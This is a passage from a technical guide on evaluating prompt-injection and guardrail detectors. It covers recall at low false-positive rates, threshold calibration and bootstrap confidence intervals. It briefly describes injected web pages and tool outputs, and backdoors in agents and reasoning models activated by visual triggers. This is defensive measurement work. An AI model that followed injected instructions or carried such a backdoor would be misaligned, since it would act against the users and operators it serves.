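Prompt Guard has the highest AUC of the five existing detectors, but InjecGuard catches more attacks at 1% FPR. Prompt Guard catches more at 0.1%, and InjecGuard is ahead again at 0.05%. Their curves must cross at least once more above 1%, because otherwise Prompt Guard could not have the higher AUC. The reversal at 0.05% deserves little weight because that FPR would allow only 12 false alarms even if all 24,000 items were benign.

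High AUCs are no more reliable as a guide to recall at low FPR. The researchers also trained PromptShield on other base models. A version with one billion parameters had an AUC of 0.960 and caught 67.3% of attacks at 1% FPR, while the 184-million-parameter version in the table had a higher AUC, 0.976, but caught only 43.2%. When they trained the largest version on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000, AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.981, but recall at 1% FPR fell from 94.8% to 62.0%.

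The largest PromptShield model is on the frontier at all four FPR targets. Part of its lead may come from its training data, which contained the same kinds of template attack as the evaluation data. The researchers did not retrain the competitors on that data. They also set every threshold on the evaluation data, which hides the error in the thresholds, and later wrote that they should have used separate validation data.

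The training data also affected the detector's false alarms. Jacob and colleagues trained one version without chatbot conversations and set thresholds for 1% FPR on application data alone. On conversations, that version had an FPR of 2.15%, compared with 1.61% for the version trained on both kinds of data. But on application data at 0.05% FPR, the version trained on both caught only 53.7% of attacks, compared with 70.9% for the version trained without conversations.

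Meta reported 71% recall at 1% FPR for Prompt Guard on its own test data, while Jacob and colleagues measured 12.8%. The nominal FPR is the same, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gap. The test data differed, and the definition of an attack may have differed too. Prompt Guard had separate outputs for jailbreaks and injections, and its injection output flagged messages as harmless as "hello!". After consulting its developers, Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak output instead. A report of recall at 1% FPR therefore needs to name the test set.

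These results describe detectors available in early 2025. Meta has since released Llama Prompt Guard 2. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and for small detectors trained for web pages. It does not test the five older detectors in the table, so its results cannot show how much recall has improved on the same inputs.

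### Choosing the target FPR

The target FPR depends on how many benign inputs the detector screens and on the consequences of each kind of error. The table shows invented detector A screening one million inputs a day, 1,000 of them attacks. The fourth column gives the number of extra false alarms per extra attack caught when the operator moves down one row. The last column is for an agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) whose task involves 20 screened tool outputs, all harmless.

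| FPR (invented) | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught | Chance that a 20-output task is interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 550 | 999 | 1.8 | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 760 | 4,995 | 19 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 125 | 18.2% |
| 1.5% | 830 | 14,985 | 167 | 26.1% |
| 5% | 920 | 49,950 | 389 | 64.2% |

The number of false alarms needed to catch one more attack rises steeply as the false-positive rate increases, because the attacks that are easiest to separate have already been caught. An operator willing to accept up to 100 false alarms to stop one more attack would choose 0.5% from this table. If a successful attack could empty a bank account and a false alarm only triggers a second automated check, 5% may be reasonable. If every flagged request is refused, even a 0.5% rate blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day.

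The last column is 1 − (1 − FPR)²⁰, which assumes that false alarms on different outputs are independent. In practice they may cluster, for instance when one task reads many similar pages. At 1% FPR, the share of tasks interrupted can be anywhere from 1%, if false alarms always come 20 at a time, to 20%, if no task ever has more than one. Measurements on working agents, where they exist, are therefore better than this formula. For planning, the formula gives an FPR of about 0.26% per output to keep interruptions to 5% of 20-output tasks, and about 0.05% to keep them to 1%.

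The number of false alarms at a given FPR depends on where the detector runs. Jacob and colleagues distinguish a detector that one application runs on its own requests from one that a model provider runs on everyone's requests. The provider's detector also has to screen a vast number of chatbot conversations that contain almost no injections, so the same FPR produces far more false alarms for very little extra protection.

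Published FPR targets vary by a factor of ten. Goehausen and Sousa use 1% because, they argue, users start to ignore or bypass a detector above about that rate, but they cite no measurements for this. Lakera, a company that sells a guardrail service, tells prospective customers that a successful trial typically has an FPR of about 0.1% on the customer's own production data. Customers choose among four preset sensitivity levels, from lenient to strict, and Lakera advises starting with a lenient one. Each level is in effect an operating point, so a recall figure for the service means little without the level at which it was measured.

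### Detectors that return only a verdict

Many detectors answer "safe" or "unsafe" without a score. If the detector is a language model and its token probabilities are available, the first token's probability can be used to compute a score, as in *TWGuard*. The score is that probability if the token is "unsafe" and 1 minus it if the token is "safe", so an answer of "safe" with probability 0.97 scores 0.03.

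That formula counts every token other than "safe" as evidence of an attack, including irrelevant ones. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" avoids this. With either formula, the evaluator should keep full numerical precision, because these probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1, and rounding them creates the ties that make low FPRs unattainable.

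In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, such as finance and law. They reported recall, FPR and F1 from verdicts rather than scores, for two reasons. First, several commercial services, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, do not reveal a score. Second, guardrails that are language models have token probabilities available, but there is no clear evidence that these are calibrated (if they were, 80% of inputs with a score of 0.8 would be unsafe).

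The first reason is decisive for the services concerned. The second is weaker, because a recall–FPR curve only needs scores that rank inputs usefully, which badly calibrated scores can do. Kang and colleagues treated all 19 guardrails alike by using verdicts throughout, but this meant comparing them at different FPRs. In the cybersecurity domain, for example, two guardrails both caught about 90% of unsafe content, but one had an F1 of 89.1% and the other 83.9%. The guardrail with the lower F1 must have flagged more safe content, and we can't tell from this comparison what its recall would be at the other's FPR.

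A detector that returns only a yes-or-no verdict appears on the plot as a single point. Some detectors give a few points because they have more than two labels. Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba, labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. *TWGuard* counts "controversial" as a flag in a strict mode and as a pass in a loose mode. The strict mode had three times the loose mode's FPR. A straight line between the two points shows what randomly switching between the modes would achieve, but not how the detector would perform at thresholds it does not offer.

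*BrowseSafe++* reports many such single points. The benchmark pairs web pages containing an injection with copies without it, and most of the injections come from live websites. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on 9,175 pairs. Fifteen returned only 0 or 1, and the sixteenth, Jev 1.13, returned a probability, which the researchers thresholded at 0.5. They also trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which returns scores.

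Their main results give F1, accuracy and FPR. Because half the pages are attacks, recall follows from the other figures:

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + FPR

The table uses this for pages in HTML form. Where a model left many pages unanswered, the two halves are no longer equal, so its recall is an approximation that also uses F1.

| Detector, on HTML pages | FPR | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
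| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | about 80% | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refused pages left out | 6.5% | about 90% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 96.5% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 97.6% | 89.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, refusals counted as flags | 23.6% | 94.3% | 86.6% |

Astra's F1 is five points higher than Opus 5.5's. Astra catches more attacks but also flags more than three times as many harmless pages, so neither model is better on both rates. Astra has the higher F1 here because half the pages are attacks. If one page in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.9% of Opus's flags would be correct, against 0.7% of Astra's. There is no threshold to adjust to bring the two models to the same FPR. A different prompt might bring them there, since the models were all instructed to prefer "safe" unless malicious intent was clear, but each new wording would need its own test.

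Fable 5.1 has two points because it refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. The right point depends on how the surrounding system handles refusals. If a refusal blocks the page, it counts as a flag. If the system sends the page to another detector instead, the evaluator needs to measure the two detectors together.

When only one of the detectors returns scores, the evaluator can still compare recall fairly by moving that detector's threshold until its FPR matches the other's. On pages in Markdown, a plain-text format, BrowseSafe-Guard's standard threshold gives 93.8% recall at 7.4% FPR, while Opus 5.5 has about 77% at 3.8%, so neither is better on both rates. But Chen and colleagues also report a stricter threshold for BrowseSafe-Guard that gives 83.5% recall at 0.9% FPR, which is better than Opus on both. Astra has 96.7% recall at 15.1% FPR on the same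 pages, and we can't tell which detector is better at that FPR because the researchers do not report BrowseSafe-Guard's recall at an FPR that high. Like PromptShield, BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on data from the same benchmark, an advantage the prompted models did not have.

Goehausen and Sousa compare their detector with published results by setting its threshold to match the competitor's FPR on each dataset where one is reported. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold on the same inputs they score makes their detector look slightly better. Where the competitor's figure falls inside their confidence interval, they call the difference noise and claim no win. For three sets of results with no published FPR, they set their threshold to give a 1% FPR. Those comparisons are not matched, since the competitor's FPR could have been well above or below 1%.

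## Setting the threshold from a finite set of benign prompts

Setting any detector's threshold at the 20th highest of the 2,000 invented benign scores gives it a 1% FPR on those prompts. Its true FPR, over the prompts' whole source, may be higher or lower. The likely size of the difference depends mostly on how many of the benign prompts the detector flags.

### Where the benign prompts come from

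The simplest procedure is to set the threshold on the same benign prompts used for the reported results, as Jacob and colleagues did before concluding that they should have used separate data. The reported FPR then matches the target by construction, so it adds no information. If the benign prompts happen to be easy, the threshold is too low and the recall too high, but the reported FPR is still 1%.

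Threshold error inflates a detector's recall most when someone picks the best of several versions. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of the invented detector and reports the one with the highest recall at 1% FPR. If the versions differ only in their threshold errors, and these errors are independent, the developer will pick the version with the lowest threshold. That version flags more prompts, both harmful and benign, so its recall is about 82% instead of 80%, and its true FPR averages about 1.35% instead of 1%.

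A separate calibration set avoids this. The evaluator sets the threshold on one group of benign prompts and counts false alarms on another, so the results can show both the target and measured false-positive rates, for example "target 1%, measured 13 of 1,000". The attacks don't need to be divided, because the threshold depends only on benign scores. The disadvantage is a less accurate threshold, because splitting the 2,000 invented benign prompts in half leaves only 1,000 to set it.

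Cross-validation uses every benign prompt both to set thresholds and to count false alarms, but never tests a threshold on the prompts used to set it. The evaluator divides the 2,000 prompts into five groups of 400, sets a threshold on four groups, counts false alarms in the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. The results are averages over these five thresholds, but the operator usually deploys a sixth, set on all 2,000 prompts. The averages therefore describe how well the procedure works on average and do not measure the deployed threshold.

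The cross-validated FPR can also be close to 1% when the threshold is wrong. If the whole sample is unusually easy, all five thresholds will be too low, but the check won't reveal this because the held-out prompts are just as easy. If the detector is retrained for each group, the retrained versions may also give scores on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one of them may not suit the final detector.

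### How far the true FPR can be from the target

We can derive the size of the error for any detector with continuous scores, provided the benign prompts are independent draws from one source.

1. Replace each benign prompt's score with the share of the whole source that scores at least as high. A prompt that only 1% of the source matches or beats gets 0.01.
2. For a randomly drawn benign prompt, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
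3. With the threshold at the kth highest of n scores, the true FPR is the kth smallest of the n shares.
4. The kth smallest share is above x only if fewer than k of the n shares are at or below x. Each share is at or below x with probability x, so this is a binomial probability:

P(true FPR > x) = Σ C(n, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

These probabilities define the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, whose mean is k / (n + 1). The distribution depends only on k and n, so the uncertainty in the FPR is the same for a good detector as for a poor one.

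| Benign prompts (n) | Threshold at | FPR on these prompts | Central 95% range of true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | highest score | 1% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10th highest | 1% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 2,000 | 20th highest | 1% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 100th highest | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 2,000 | 2nd highest | 0.1% | 0.01% to 0.28% |

For the invented detector, the true FPR is above 1% for about 47% of possible calibration sets. If the curve measured earlier is accurate, a true FPR between 0.6% and 1.5% corresponds to recall between about 77% and 83%. An interval for recall at 1% FPR therefore has to account for error in the threshold as well as the choice of attacks.

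The relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of false alarms, so it doesn't depend directly on the number of prompts. Getting within about 20% of the target 95% of the time takes around 100 false alarms, which requires 10,000 benign prompts for a 1% target and 100,000 for 0.1%. The invented detector's 55% recall at 0.1% FPR uses a threshold set by two prompts, so its true FPR could easily be more than twice the target.

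With only 100 calibration prompts, every threshold that flags exactly one of them has a measured FPR of 1%, but the choice among these thresholds also affects the true FPR. If the threshold is set at the highest score, the true FPR averages 0.99% and exceeds 2.95% one time in twenty. If it is set just above the second-highest score, the true FPR averages almost 2% and exceeds about 4.7% one time in twenty.

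In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a detector that protects chatbots built for one purpose, such as giving recipes. It uses the model's internal activations to recognise requests that the chatbot's instructions forbid, even when an attacker has disguised them. The researchers set the threshold for an FPR of at most 1% on 100 randomly chosen benign queries, then measured the FPR on the rest.

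| Chatbot and underlying model | Measured FPR |
|---|---|
| Recipes, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.85% |
| Recipes, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 2.68% |
| Recipes, Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.34% |
| Career advice, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.34% |
| Factory monitoring, Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.67% |

Three of the five are above the 1% limit. With five independent calibrations on 100 queries, about two true FPRs would exceed 1% by chance if each threshold were at the highest score, and about four if each were just above the second highest. The results therefore give no reason to suspect a calibration mistake, but they show that a 1% limit set on 100 queries does little to guarantee a true FPR below 1%.

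The same uncertainty affects comparisons. Wang and colleagues calibrated three competing detectors the same way and concluded that PVDetector had the lowest FPR. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, a competitor that flags improbable text had an FPR of 2.46%, against PVDetector's 2.68%. Neither ranking is very informative when each threshold is set from 100 queries. The conclusion that PVDetector misses few attacks is better supported. In the main experiments it missed at most 0.33% of any type of attack, even on the model where its FPR was only 0.34%, so its high recall did not depend on a threshold that happened to be too low.

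### Guaranteeing a limit with stated confidence

An operator who has promised customers an FPR of at most 1% may not accept a 47% chance of exceeding it. The solution is to choose a stricter threshold, using the same binomial probabilities. For a limit α and an acceptable risk δ of exceeding it, the evaluator finds the largest k for which

Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summed over j from 0 to k − 1

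and puts the threshold at the kth highest benign score. With 2,000 prompts, a 1% limit and a 5% risk, k is 13. The evaluator allows 13 flags instead of 20, and the true FPR then exceeds 1% for only about 4% of calibration sets.

Limiting one kind of error in this way while keeping the other as low as possible is called Neyman–Pearson classification. Tong and colleagues developed a threshold rule of this form for it. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, uses an equivalent rule for systems that look for defects in photographs of manufactured parts, where photographs of sound parts take the place of benign prompts.

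Deng also proves that the guarantee holds with tied scores if the detector flags only inputs that score strictly above the threshold. Flagging inputs at the threshold too could include a whole group of ties and push the FPR above the limit. With 2,000 distinct scores, the strict version flags 12 of the calibration prompts instead of 13, which makes no difference to the true FPR.

With too few benign examples, even the highest benign score is not a strict enough threshold. The probability that all n benign scores fall below the cutoff for the top α of the source is (1 − α)ⁿ, which must be no more than δ. The smallest usable n is therefore log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up.

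| FPR limit | Fewest independent benign examples for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

The number of benign prompts needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the false-positive limit, or 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. The invented test set has 2,000, so a threshold at its highest benign score would give only 86% confidence that the false-positive rate is within the limit.

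Having just enough examples also lowers recall, because the threshold has to be much stricter than the limit alone would require. The next table shows this for a 1% limit at 95% confidence. The last column gives recall, interpolated between the measured points on the invented detector's curve.

| Benign examples | Threshold at | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
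| 299 | highest score | 0.33% | about 67% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | about 76% |
| 2,000 | 13th highest | 0.65% | about 77% |
| 5,000 | 39th highest | 0.78% | about 78% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | about 79% |

Increasing the number of benign prompts from 299 to 1,000 raises recall by about nine points, and increasing it to 10,000 adds about three more. Benign prompts are usually easier to collect than attacks, so for this invented detector, collecting the first 700 extra prompts would probably be an easier way to raise recall than improving the detector.

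Deng tested the rule with 150 images of sound parts, a 10% limit and 95% confidence. On one collection of photographs, the average FPR on separate images ranged from 4.8% to 6.8% across combinations of detector and imaging method. On another, using two detectors and three random divisions of the data, five of the six measured FPRs were between 4.8% and 9.2%, but the sixth was 12.3% (97 of 786 images). One such result is compatible with the guarantee, which allows a small share of calibration sets to fail, but an operator who needs a limit to hold in practice should still measure the FPR on fresh inputs.

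### Guarantees that hold only on average

Many papers use split conformal calibration instead, which also comes with a finite-sample guarantee and needs less data. It puts the threshold at the kth highest calibration score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. The true FPR then averages k / (n + 1), which is at most α. This average is over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so any single set can still give a true FPR well above α.

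| 1% target | Split conformal | Neyman–Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with 2,000 benign prompts | 20th highest | 13th highest |
| Average true FPR | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% | 47% | 4% |
| Fewest benign examples | 99 | 299 |
| Recall (invented) | 80% | about 77% |

With 2,000 prompts, the conformal method gives the same threshold that the invented detector uses. The method's guarantee about the average FPR is correct, but it does not make this particular threshold more reliable.

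Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, report how much the FPR can vary from one calibration to the next. Their detector monitors agents that operate a phone from screenshots, and flags backdoors, which are harmful behaviours trained into a model and activated by a visual trigger on the screen. They set a conformal threshold for a 1% FPR and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of their harmless data into calibration and test sets. Overall, the FPR was between 0.6% and 0.8%, depending on the type of backdoor, but in the worst split the detector flagged 7 of 298 harmless steps, or 2.3%.

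As Kou and colleagues point out, that result does not contradict the guarantee. It is also unsurprising. The sets used to fix the final threshold had 246 to 359 steps, so the second or third highest score determined it. If a calibration set and a test set each have 300 steps from the same source, each of the highest-scoring steps among the 600 is equally likely to belong to either set. Seven or more test steps then score above the third highest calibration step about 9% of the time, and above the second highest about 4% of the time, so one such division in 20 is close to what chance predicts.

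Rounding k down also helps explain why the overall FPR was below 1%. A threshold at the second highest of 290 scores gives an average FPR of 0.69%. With very small calibration sets, rounding down leaves no usable threshold. When Kou and colleagues reduced the calibration data to 100 steps and used half of them to set the final threshold, the lowest FPR they could guarantee was 1 in 51, or about 2%.

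The appropriate guarantee depends on how often someone sets a threshold. A company that calibrates a separate threshold for each of 500 customers may care mainly about the average FPR, since thresholds that are too low for some customers are balanced by others that are too high. Each customer has only one threshold, so the stricter rule would serve them better.

Both guarantees require live benign inputs to resemble the calibration set, and they can fail badly otherwise. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used conformal calibration to find images that an attacker had planted in training data. With 100 clean calibration images and a 5% target, the measured FPR ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, depending on the dataset and how unbalanced its classes were. The rule should give a true FPR above about 11% only one time in 40, so the small calibration set cannot explain 31.2%. The clean test images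 probably received different scores from the calibration images, and more calibration images of the same kind would not have fixed that.

### Duplicates and pooled sources

The sample sizes above count independent examples. A file of 2,000 benign prompts may contain far fewer if it includes copies, light rewordings, or many segments of the same document.

Suppose the 2,000 invented benign prompts were 500 distinct prompts, each copied four times. The 20 flagged rows would then be only five distinct prompts, and the central 95% range for the true FPR would widen from 0.6%–1.5% to about 0.3%–2.0%. An evaluator who counted rows would set the threshold at the 13th highest score, which belongs to the fourth highest-scoring distinct prompt, and would have about 74% confidence that the true FPR is within the 1% limit, instead of 95%. The correct threshold for 500 independent prompts is the second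 highest score.

Evaluators should keep repeated prompts that reflect how common a prompt is in live traffic. For example, if users often type "hello" and the evaluator samples their messages independently, "hello" will appear several times. The evaluator should then use the strict version of the rule, which allows for ties. Repeats created by copying or by filling in the same template should be removed. For related inputs, such as several messages from one conversation, Deng advises calibrating on the independent unit, which here would be the conversation.

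Duplicates also make a measured FPR look more precise than it is. Over their 20 divisions, Kou and colleagues tested 6,255 harmless steps, but only 1,526 were distinct, and these came from 427 apps. For one type of backdoor, treating all 6,255 steps as independent gave an FPR interval of 0.6% to 1.1%, while allowing for repeated steps and similarities within each app widened it to 0.53% to 1.21%.

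Pooling benign prompts from several sources causes a different problem, because the same threshold can produce a different FPR for each source. Suppose the invented benign set consisted of 1,000 chatbot questions and 1,000 programming requests, and 18 of the 20 false alarms were programming requests. The pooled FPR would be 1%, but the rate would be 0.2% for chatbot questions and 1.8% for programming requests. If 90% of live benign traffic were programming requests and the rest were chatbot questions, the live FPR would be 1.64%. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would make the pooled estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the live rate.

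An operator who knows the live proportions can draw the calibration set to match them. If the proportions vary, or if users of every source need the same protection from false alarms, the operator can calibrate each source separately and then either give each its own threshold or use the strictest one for all. Separate calibration takes more data. To be 95% confident that none of five sources exceeds a 1% false-positive rate, the evaluator can allow each source a 1% risk of exceeding it, which requires at least 459 independent benign examples per source, or 2,295 in total. The same confidence for the pooled traffic alone requires only 299.

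## Bootstrap intervals for recall at a fixed false-positive rate

An interval for the hypothetical detector's 80% recall at 1% FPR has to account for chance variation in both the sampled attacks and the threshold. An ordinary interval for a proportion accounts only for variation in the attacks. The bootstrap can account for both by drawing new test sets from the original one, treating it as a stand-in for the source it came from.

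### The procedure

For recall at 1% FPR on the invented test set, the evaluator does the following:

1. Draw 2,000 benign prompts at random from the 2,000 in the test set, putting each one back before the next draw. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Draw 1,000 attacks from the 1,000 in the test set in the same way.
3. Set the threshold at the 20th highest score among the redrawn benign prompts.
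4. Count the redrawn attacks that reach the threshold, and divide by 1,000.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 several thousand times, keeping each recall.
6. Sort the recalls. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

The detector does not have to run again, because each prompt keeps the score it already has.

In one resample, the 20 benign prompts that the detector originally flagged might appear a total of 26 times. The 20th highest score in the resample is then roughly the 15th highest score in the original set. This stricter threshold lowers recall to about 78%, even if the attacks stay the same. In about 95% of resamples, the threshold is between the 13th and 30th highest original scores, which correspond to recalls of about 77% and 83% on the invented curve.

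In *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024) give the same procedure for medical tests. They call intervals around the curve "deceptively simple" because the evaluator estimates both the FPR and recall.

### Frozen and reset thresholds

Whether to carry out step 3 depends on what the interval is for. Suppose an operator has installed the invented detector with its threshold fixed at 0.93 and wants to know what share of attacks it will catch. The threshold won't change with new benign prompts, so the bootstrap should keep it at 0.93. Recall is then a simple proportion, and a standard formula such as the Wilson interval gives 77.4% to 82.4% without resampling. The FPR at this threshold is also uncertain, so the operator needs its range too, which is 0.6% to 1.5%.

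"80% recall at 1% FPR" describes the point on the detector's curve where the threshold flags exactly 1% of the whole benign source. That threshold is unknown, so it has to be estimated again in each resample.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in their paper on *pROC*, a widely used R package, say that these two kinds of interval "answer different questions". Their example is a clinical score for predicting which of 141 patients would do badly after a brain haemorrhage. At a fixed threshold of 4.5, the interval was 26.0% to 54.0% for sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and 89.0% to 98.9% for specificity. At a fixed specificity of 90%, which is a 10% FPR, the sensitivity interval was 32.8% to 68.8%. Robin and colleagues consider it wrong to report the first sensitivity interval without the specificity interval.

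If the threshold comes from a separate calibration set, the evaluator has to decide which set to redraw:

| Question | Calibration prompts | Benign test prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with the frozen threshold | leave alone | not used | redraw |
| FPR with the frozen threshold | leave alone | redraw | not used |
| Recall at a true FPR of 1% | redraw, and reset the threshold | not used | redraw |

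Resampling the benign test prompts has no effect on recall when they aren't used to set the threshold. An evaluator who resamples them but not the calibration set therefore gets an interval for recall at the frozen threshold, even if the caption describes it differently.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole calibration inside the bootstrap. The detector looks for reasoning that a hidden trigger in an image has diverted to an attacker's answer, and the researchers use 50 clean reasoning traces to set its threshold for a 5% FPR. In each of 2,000 resamples, they redraw the test items with replacement, split them again into calibration and test groups, and recalibrate. Copies of the same clean trace can land in both groups, so that the trace is tested against a threshold it helped set. The researchers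 leave such traces out when they estimate the FPR.

The same rule applies to anything else the evaluator estimates from the data. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) fits a curve with an extra parameter for the shape of the scores. Keeping that parameter fixed across resamples can make the intervals cover the true value much less often than they should.

### How much the threshold adds

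An approximate formula shows how far the two intervals differ. Let R be recall, t the FPR, s the slope of the recall–FPR curve at t, n₁ the number of attacks and n₀ the number of benign prompts. With the threshold reset, the variance of measured recall is about

R(1 − R)/n₁ + s² t(1 − t)/n₀

The first term is the variance of a proportion, and it is the only term left when the threshold is frozen. The second term arises because a threshold set on n₀ benign prompts typically misses the target FPR by about √(t(1 − t)/n₀), and each percentage point of error in FPR changes recall by s points. The terms add because the evaluator samples attacks and benign prompts independently.

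On the invented curve, recall rises from 76% at 0.5% FPR to 83% at 1.5%, so s is about 7. With R = 0.80, t = 0.01, n₁ = 1,000 and n₀ = 2,000:

- Attack term = 0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.000160
- Threshold term = 49 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000 = 0.000243
- Half-width with the threshold frozen = 1.96 × √0.000160 = 2.5 points
- Half-width with the threshold reset = 1.96 × √0.000403 = 3.9 points

Setting the threshold at the 20th highest of 2,000 benign scores therefore contributes more uncertainty than the attacks do. If the evaluator published the 2.5-point interval as a 95% interval for recall at a true 1% FPR, its actual coverage would be about 78%.

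The formula also helps in deciding what to collect next.

| Attacks (invented) | Benign prompts | Half-width, frozen | Half-width, reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.5 points | 2.8 points |

Doubling the benign prompts narrows the reset interval more than doubling the attacks.

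The slope is the hardest part of the formula to estimate reliably. It equals the density of attack scores divided by the density of benign scores at the threshold, and few benign prompts score that high. *Interval estimation for operating characteristic of continuous biomarkers* names these densities as the main obstacle to a formula-based interval. On the invented curve, the slope is 8 in the segment below 1% FPR and 6 in the segment above it, so the half-width is 4.3 or 3.6 points depending on which slope is used. The bootstrap does not require an estimate of the slope.

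Dowd and colleagues simulated the effect of treating the threshold as known, as a Wilson interval does. They drew 60 scores for each class from two overlapping bell curves, 1,000 times over, and built a Wilson interval and a bootstrap interval each time. At 6.7% FPR, where true recall was 50%, the Wilson interval covered the true recall 72% of the time and the bootstrap interval 96%. The variance formula predicts 71% for the Wilson interval, so the formula works well here even with small samples. The bootstrap intervals had better coverage but were wider, averaging 45 points compared with 24 for the Wilson intervals.

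Real detectors can have much steeper curves than the invented one. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, prompted two general-purpose models to judge whether a tool's output was meant to make an agent do something its user had not requested. The test used 585 benign outputs and 432 with injections, all from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. The last column of the table below shows the approximate interval from the attack term alone.

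| Judge | Recall at 1% FPR | Liu's 95% interval | With the threshold frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 52.5% to 62.7% | 52.7% to 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 26.6% to 75.2% | 50.6% to 60.0% |

For the Qwen judge, uncertainty in the threshold adds almost nothing to the interval's width, so the recall curve must be nearly flat around 1% FPR. For the Llama judge, the interval is five times as wide as variation in the attacks alone would make it. Liu attributes this to a few high-scoring benign outputs that make the 1% threshold unstable. A table with only the two recall figures would not have shown this difference.

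Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the bootstrap treats every prompt as separate and many may be copies. Replaying AgentDojo's tasks without attacks gives 339 outputs. Judging by the counts, 195 of these seem to contain no place for an injection and to appear in the test three times, once for each attack template (3 × 195 = 585). If so, about two distinct outputs determine the threshold.

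### Keeping groups at their original size

Steps 1 and 2 use stratified resampling, drawing benign prompts and attacks separately so that every resample has 2,000 benign prompts and 1,000 attacks. Drawing from the pooled 3,000 would let the number of attacks vary by about 26 either way, which hardly affects overall recall. Dowd and colleagues use separate draws where the study design fixed the size of each class and pooled draws where it did not. Guardrail evaluators usually fix the class sizes.

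An evaluator can also stratify by source, as Goehausen and Sousa do, so that every resample has the same number of prompts from each benchmark. The interval then describes performance on that particular mixture of benchmarks.

Stratifying by attack category matters most for the smallest categories. If a category has only three of a test set's 1,000 attacks, about 5% of unstratified resamples contain none of them, since (1 − 3/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The category's recall is undefined in those resamples. If the software records it as 0, the lower limit of the category's interval falls to 0, because that limit is the 2.5th percentile and about 5% of the values are 0. Stratification prevents this, but it cannot give a useful interval for a category like the multi-turn attacks in the invented example, where the detector caught all 12 and every resample therefore gives 100% recall.

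Stratifying by category also narrows the interval for overall recall slightly. With the threshold frozen, the invented detector's half-width falls from 2.5 points to 2.3, because every resample has the same share of easy direct overrides. The narrower interval is right if the evaluator chose the mix of categories, for example by writing 600 direct overrides. If the 1,000 attacks were a random sample of live attacks, the mix is uncertain and should vary between resamples.

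### From resamples to limits

The percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled values. With 1,000 resamples, the limits are roughly the 25th and 975th smallest values. Anglin warns that this interval is often inaccurate for small or moderate samples when the true rate is close to 0 or 1.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, takes different percentiles from the same sorted list. It uses two corrections:

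- The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of resampled recalls that fall below the original one. If that share is exactly half, z₀ is 0.
- The acceleration, a, measures skew. The evaluator estimates it by leaving out one example at a time and recomputing recall.

With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the lower limit is at the percentile

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

and the upper limit uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. If both corrections are 0, these are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. Suppose instead that 55% of the invented detector's resampled recalls were below 80%, with no acceleration. Then z₀ would be 0.126, and the limits would move to the 4.4th and 98.6th percentiles, shifting the whole interval upwards. For recall at a fixed FPR, the acceleration is hard to estimate well, because leaving out one benign prompt either moves the threshold to a neighbouring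 score or does not move it at all.

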